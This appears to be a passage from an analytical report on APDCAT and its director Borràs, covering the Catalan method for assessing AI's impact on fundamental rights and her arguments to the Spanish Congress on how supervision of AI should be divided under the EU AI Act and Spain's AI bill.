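Simón Castellano considers the model a pioneering reference, mainly because it applies the new legal duty to real cases. He also values its comparison of risks before and after mitigation, since a list of measures does not show that they work. His main reservation is that the model's value will depend on how APDCAT updates it as new cases come in.

Other methods are broader than the Catalan model, though the Catalan model addresses Article 27 more directly. The Dutch government's AI Impact Assessment, whose second version dates from December 2024, also covers ethics, sustainability, wider social effects and whether an organisation should use AI at all. The guidelines of AgID, Italy's agency for digital government, include rights assessment throughout the life cycle of a public AI system.

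The Catalan approach is also less detailed than some academic proposals. Simón Castellano considers a method by Bertaina and colleagues the most complete. It covers all fifty rights in the EU's Charter, adds the duration of the harm as a separate factor and calculates risks for different groups of people before combining them. The Catalan approach is quicker and easier to explain, but a low exposure rating could hide a serious risk to a small minority.

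Mantelero and colleagues kept the method short because they think long checklists distract from the rights. In *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), the European non-profit law centre ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights also warn against treating a FRIA as a checklist. However, a short method relies heavily on expert judgement. The team in the cancer case pointed out that data protection officers know privacy law but not necessarily the law on other rights. The university team found it particularly hard to estimate the risk remaining after mitigation. The published cases do not test whether two teams would give the same system the same ratings.

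Many organisations will have to do both a FRIA and a data protection impact assessment. APDCAT says its network is working on combining the two.

### Benefits, bias and public education

According to APDCAT (2025), Borràs spoke of AI's "endless benefits" at a summer course in Santander in July 2025 and said that society should make the most of them. She also called for public awareness, government commitment and adequate tools for supervisory bodies. At a conference of European data protection authorities in Georgia, she said that badly designed or badly used AI endangers individual rights and the foundations of democracy.

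Her most concrete examples of harm concern bias. She told ARA that an algorithm can help decide who receives a loan or financial aid, but it should consider applicants' own circumstances and not penalise them for living in a poor neighbourhood. She compared the cancer case to medicine's past practice of giving men and women the same doses, which later proved wrong for some treatments. In both examples, a pattern that holds for one group leads to a bad decision about a person, and she wants developers and users to look for such errors before a system goes into use. At the forum in Mataró, she advised students to keep end users and their rights in mind when designing AI.

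She also wants the public to understand the technology, and gives priority to children and teenagers. At a meeting of Ibero-American regulators in Colombia, she said they are the group most vulnerable to social networks because they are still developing. APDCAT advised the Catalan public broadcaster on *INFLUENX3R*, a talent show in which young people compete to create online content while respecting other people's privacy. Short, humorous videos accompany the show and cover topics including the dangers of AI. The authority also trains teachers and organises activities in libraries.

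## Who does Borràs think should supervise AI?

Borràs thinks data protection authorities should have a larger role in supervising AI, and that APDCAT should have that role in the Catalan public sector. She explained why on 26 March 2026, at the hearing in the Spanish Congress where two deputies also attacked her suitability. Most of her statement was about a bill on digital services, but she applied the same argument to AI.

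### How the AI Act divides supervision

The AI Act lets each EU country choose its own supervisors. Market surveillance authorities have the strongest powers. They can inspect an AI system, demand its technical documents and training data, order corrections, take it off the market and penalise those responsible.

Article 77 gives a smaller role to public bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen, labour inspectorates and data protection authorities. In the version the EU adopted in 2024, these bodies can demand the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need them for their own work. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has violated people's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Article 77 does not let them order corrections or impose fines.

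APDCAT is already an Article 77 body. The transcript of Borràs's statement published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) puts the number of other bodies with this role at 33 in the Catalan version and three in the Spanish. *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*, the official list from AESIA, the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, was updated in October 2025 and includes APDCAT and 35 other bodies. The Spanish figure is clearly a mistake, while the Catalan one may come from an earlier version of the list. Four of the 36 listed bodies are Catalan: APDCAT, the ombudsman, the media regulator and the labour inspectorate.

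APDCAT does not need the AI Act to investigate a town council's AI system that misuses personal data, because the GDPR already allows this. The AI Act provides for "sandboxes", where developers test new systems under official supervision. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the authorities running a sandbox must involve data protection authorities if the systems use personal data.

### The argument to Congress

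Borràs said that APDCAT has the same powers and duties as the AEPD, and that the two differ only in which organisations they supervise.

She then cited passages in the Digital Services Act, the Data Act and the AI Act showing that these newer EU laws leave the GDPR in force. She concluded that if APDCAT supervises how Catalan public bodies use personal data under the GDPR, it should hold the matching powers under the newer laws, because both sets of powers concern the control of personal data. In her view, giving those powers only to the AEPD would breach Catalonia's Statute of Autonomy and Spain's data protection law, and would be unconstitutional.

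The digital services bill would amend a 2002 law on online services so that only the AEPD enforced two bans in the Digital Services Act. These stop online platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, and from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Borràs pointed out that the 2002 law's reference to the AEPD's power to impose penalties dated from 2003, when APDCAT had only just started work and Spain had no Basque or Andalusian authority. She asked Congress to add all three regional authorities to the articles on supervision and penalties.

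The bill's treatment of regional media was a good comparison for her argument. The bill would let the Catalan competition authority examine concentration among regional media and would give other duties to the Catalan media regulator. But it kept the rule under which the AEPD punishes broadcasters that use children's data commercially, including regional and local ones. It is hard to see why regional bodies should supervise a Catalan broadcaster's ownership but not its use of data.

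Her amendments would have little practical effect, however, and would matter mainly for online services that Catalan public bodies run. Private social networks, including the advertisements they show to Catalan children, would stay outside APDCAT's remit. Mellado, a Socialist deputy, told her that regional powers would cause no problem in the negotiations on the bill.

### What the AI bill would give APDCAT

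Borràs was more satisfied with the draft AI law. The text that the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública published in March 2025 names the AEPD and the regional data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities, each within its own area (Article 6.3). She asked Congress to keep all four authorities in the final law.

The government's bill does keep them, in what is now Article 5.3. But the text that the Congreso de los Diputados published as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026) changes which systems they would supervise:

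| AI systems | March 2025 draft | June 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Education, employment and access to public benefits | AESIA | AESIA |
| Facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, outside policing, borders, courts and elections | AESIA | Data protection authorities |
| Law enforcement | Data protection authorities | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Data protection authorities | Data protection authorities |
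| Databases built by mass collection of facial images, a banned practice | AESIA | Data protection authorities |

Under the new division, APDCAT would supervise facial recognition in Catalan hospitals, universities and town halls, a technology Borràs had warned the Catalan Parliament about. It would probably not supervise the AI used by the Catalan police, although the draft seemed to give it that role. Border control is a matter for the Spanish state, so that part of the list adds little to APDCAT's work.

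AESIA would supervise most of the systems for which APDCAT developed its FRIA model. A Catalan council that uses an algorithm to distribute social aid would report its assessment to AESIA, and so would a university that uses one to predict which students will drop out. APDCAT could still ask for documents under Article 77 and enforce the GDPR.

As in data protection, APDCAT could warn public bodies and order corrections, but not fine them.

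### Cooperation and the wolf

Borràs thought the draft AI law divided the work well enough. Her main criticism was that it had no rules for how the market surveillance authorities should relate to the data protection authorities and the Article 77 bodies, which she said could make cooperation harder.

The bill published in June answers much of this criticism:

- An authority whose decision may affect another's powers must first ask for its opinion, and the other has ten working days to reply.
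- If a high-risk system complies with the AI Act but still endangers fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must notify the relevant Article 77 bodies within ten working days and ask for their opinion.
- An Article 77 body that finds signs of an offence must pass its evidence to the market surveillance authority.
- A joint commission, chaired by AESIA and including the regional authorities, exchanges information and good practice.

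The commission's decisions would not bind independent administrative authorities, which presumably include APDCAT. This protects their independence, but two of them could then interpret the same rule differently.

Borràs also joked that Congress should not set the wolf to guard the sheep. She had just spoken of balancing innovation with privacy, and did not say who the wolf was. She probably meant that an organisation with an interest in promoting AI should not also supervise it. That objection could be made to AESIA, which is attached to the ministry that promotes Spain's AI industry. APDCAT has a similar difficulty, because it would check the systems of the Catalan government, which it depends on for its budget.

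### Her answers to the deputies

Besides the division of powers, several deputies were worried about profiling. Borràs agreed that the risks were high, because large collections of data combined with AI can reveal a lot about a person. She offered the FRIA model as part of the answer. Andala, a deputy from the left-wing alliance Sumar, had said that regulators struggle to pursue profiling unless they can see how the algorithms work, but Borràs did not address that point.

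On minors, she said that the problem was complex and that recent court rulings should help. She warned that companies and governments must not use child protection as an excuse to obtain data from private communications. As an example of good cooperation with the AEPD, she cited a ten-point guide to large digital platforms in schools, which the four Spanish data protection authorities had published together that Monday.

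On relations with Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, Borràs cited a court ruling on Meta. She said it requires a competition authority whose case depends on data protection to consult the responsible data protection authority, unless that authority has already taken a position. The ruling supports her point that authorities with different tasks need clear rules for consulting each other.

Asked about excessive bureaucracy, Borràs accepted the EU's plan to simplify its digital laws as long as it did not reduce the protection those laws provide. European data protection authorities had taken the same position in January 2026. According to Mondaq, they supported practical changes to the AI Act but opposed any weakening of fundamental rights.

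She left other questions unanswered. Pilar Calvo of Junts had asked what limits should apply to biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial scans. Andala had asked whether APDCAT had begun discussing coordination with AESIA. The two organisations were at least in contact, since APDCAT reports that Borràs shared a panel with an AESIA representative in Santander in July 2025. Francesc-Marc Álvaro, a deputy for ERC, asked whether the draft AI law was flexible enough and what its weak points were. Her replies added nothing to her earlier criticism about cooperation.

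Borràs had about ten minutes to answer a long list of questions and spent part of that time defending her appointment. But when the chair offered her about five more minutes, she declined to add anything and promised to send information about APDCAT's activities instead.

### Does the argument hold?

Borràs was right that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from limited exceptions. One exception lets developers use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

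This premise does not fully support her conclusion. If the GDPR is unaffected, APDCAT keeps its existing powers but does not automatically gain new ones under other laws. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and many of its requirements, such as accuracy and technical documentation, apply whether or not a system uses personal data. Her argument is strongest where Spain has already decided to give a task to data protection authorities, because it then makes sense to follow the existing division between the AEPD and the regional authorities. The AI bill follows that division, but the digital services bill did not.

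To argue for a wider role, Borràs cited Statement 3/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. According to the law firm Garrigues (2024), the board recommended that countries without a supervisor appoint their data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI. It was concerned that separate authorities might reach conflicting decisions.

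The statement only partly supports Borràs's view. Spain was already setting up AESIA, and the board stressed cooperation between the two kinds of authority in countries in that position. The board's members also had an interest in the outcome, because they were recommending themselves for the work.

The concern about conflicting decisions can also count against her proposal. Under the bill, a company that sold the same facial recognition system to a Catalan hospital, a Basque hospital and a private firm could have to deal with three data protection authorities. In the July amendments, published by the Council of the EU, EU legislators say that supervision under sectoral and national laws should not create overlaps or divergent enforcement. This aim would favour a single specialised supervisor, although the passage does not call for one.

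The Spanish government's bill is a compromise. It divides supervision among several authorities because they have the necessary expertise, but makes AESIA the single point of contact for the EU and has it run a central window for complaints. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a presentation from the prime minister's office, describes AESIA as the "arbiter". It lists the AEPD among the sector authorities but none of its regional counterparts, even though the bill gives them the same role as the AEPD. Ireland is moving in a similar direction, with a new AI office alongside other supervisors, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' August 2026 dossier on the bill.

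### A Catalan framework

When she presented the FRIA model in January 2025, Borràs also called on the Parliament and government of Catalonia to define a Catalan legal framework for AI. APDCAT reports that she wanted the framework to reconcile competitiveness with the defence of everyone's rights, and that she said the AI Act had strengthened the role of data protection authorities. She did not say what the framework should contain.

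The Spanish bill would leave some room for Catalan rules. Its requirements for a public inventory of AI systems and an AI officer in each public body apply only to the Spanish state's own administration, because the regions have the right to organise theirs. Catalonia could therefore adopt similar rules for the Generalitat, but it could not use them to take over the supervision that the Spanish law assigned to AESIA.

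### The bills and APDCAT's resources

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) announced on 26 May that the government had approved the AI bill and was sending it to Congress. In August the bill was with the Economy committee, which had heard Borràs. Parts of it are organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress, so the Catalan parties that supported her at the hearing may have some influence over the final text. The digital services bill was also in committee when she spoke.

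The EU's decision to postpone the rules on high-risk systems gives APDCAT time to prepare, but not the staff or money it would need. Under the bill, market surveillance authorities would report every two years on whether their staff and funding were adequate, and AESIA could give them technical help by agreement. Borràs made a legal case for giving APDCAT the powers but did not show that it could use them well. She had asked for more resources before, but she did not tell Congress how many specialists the authority had or what the new role would cost.
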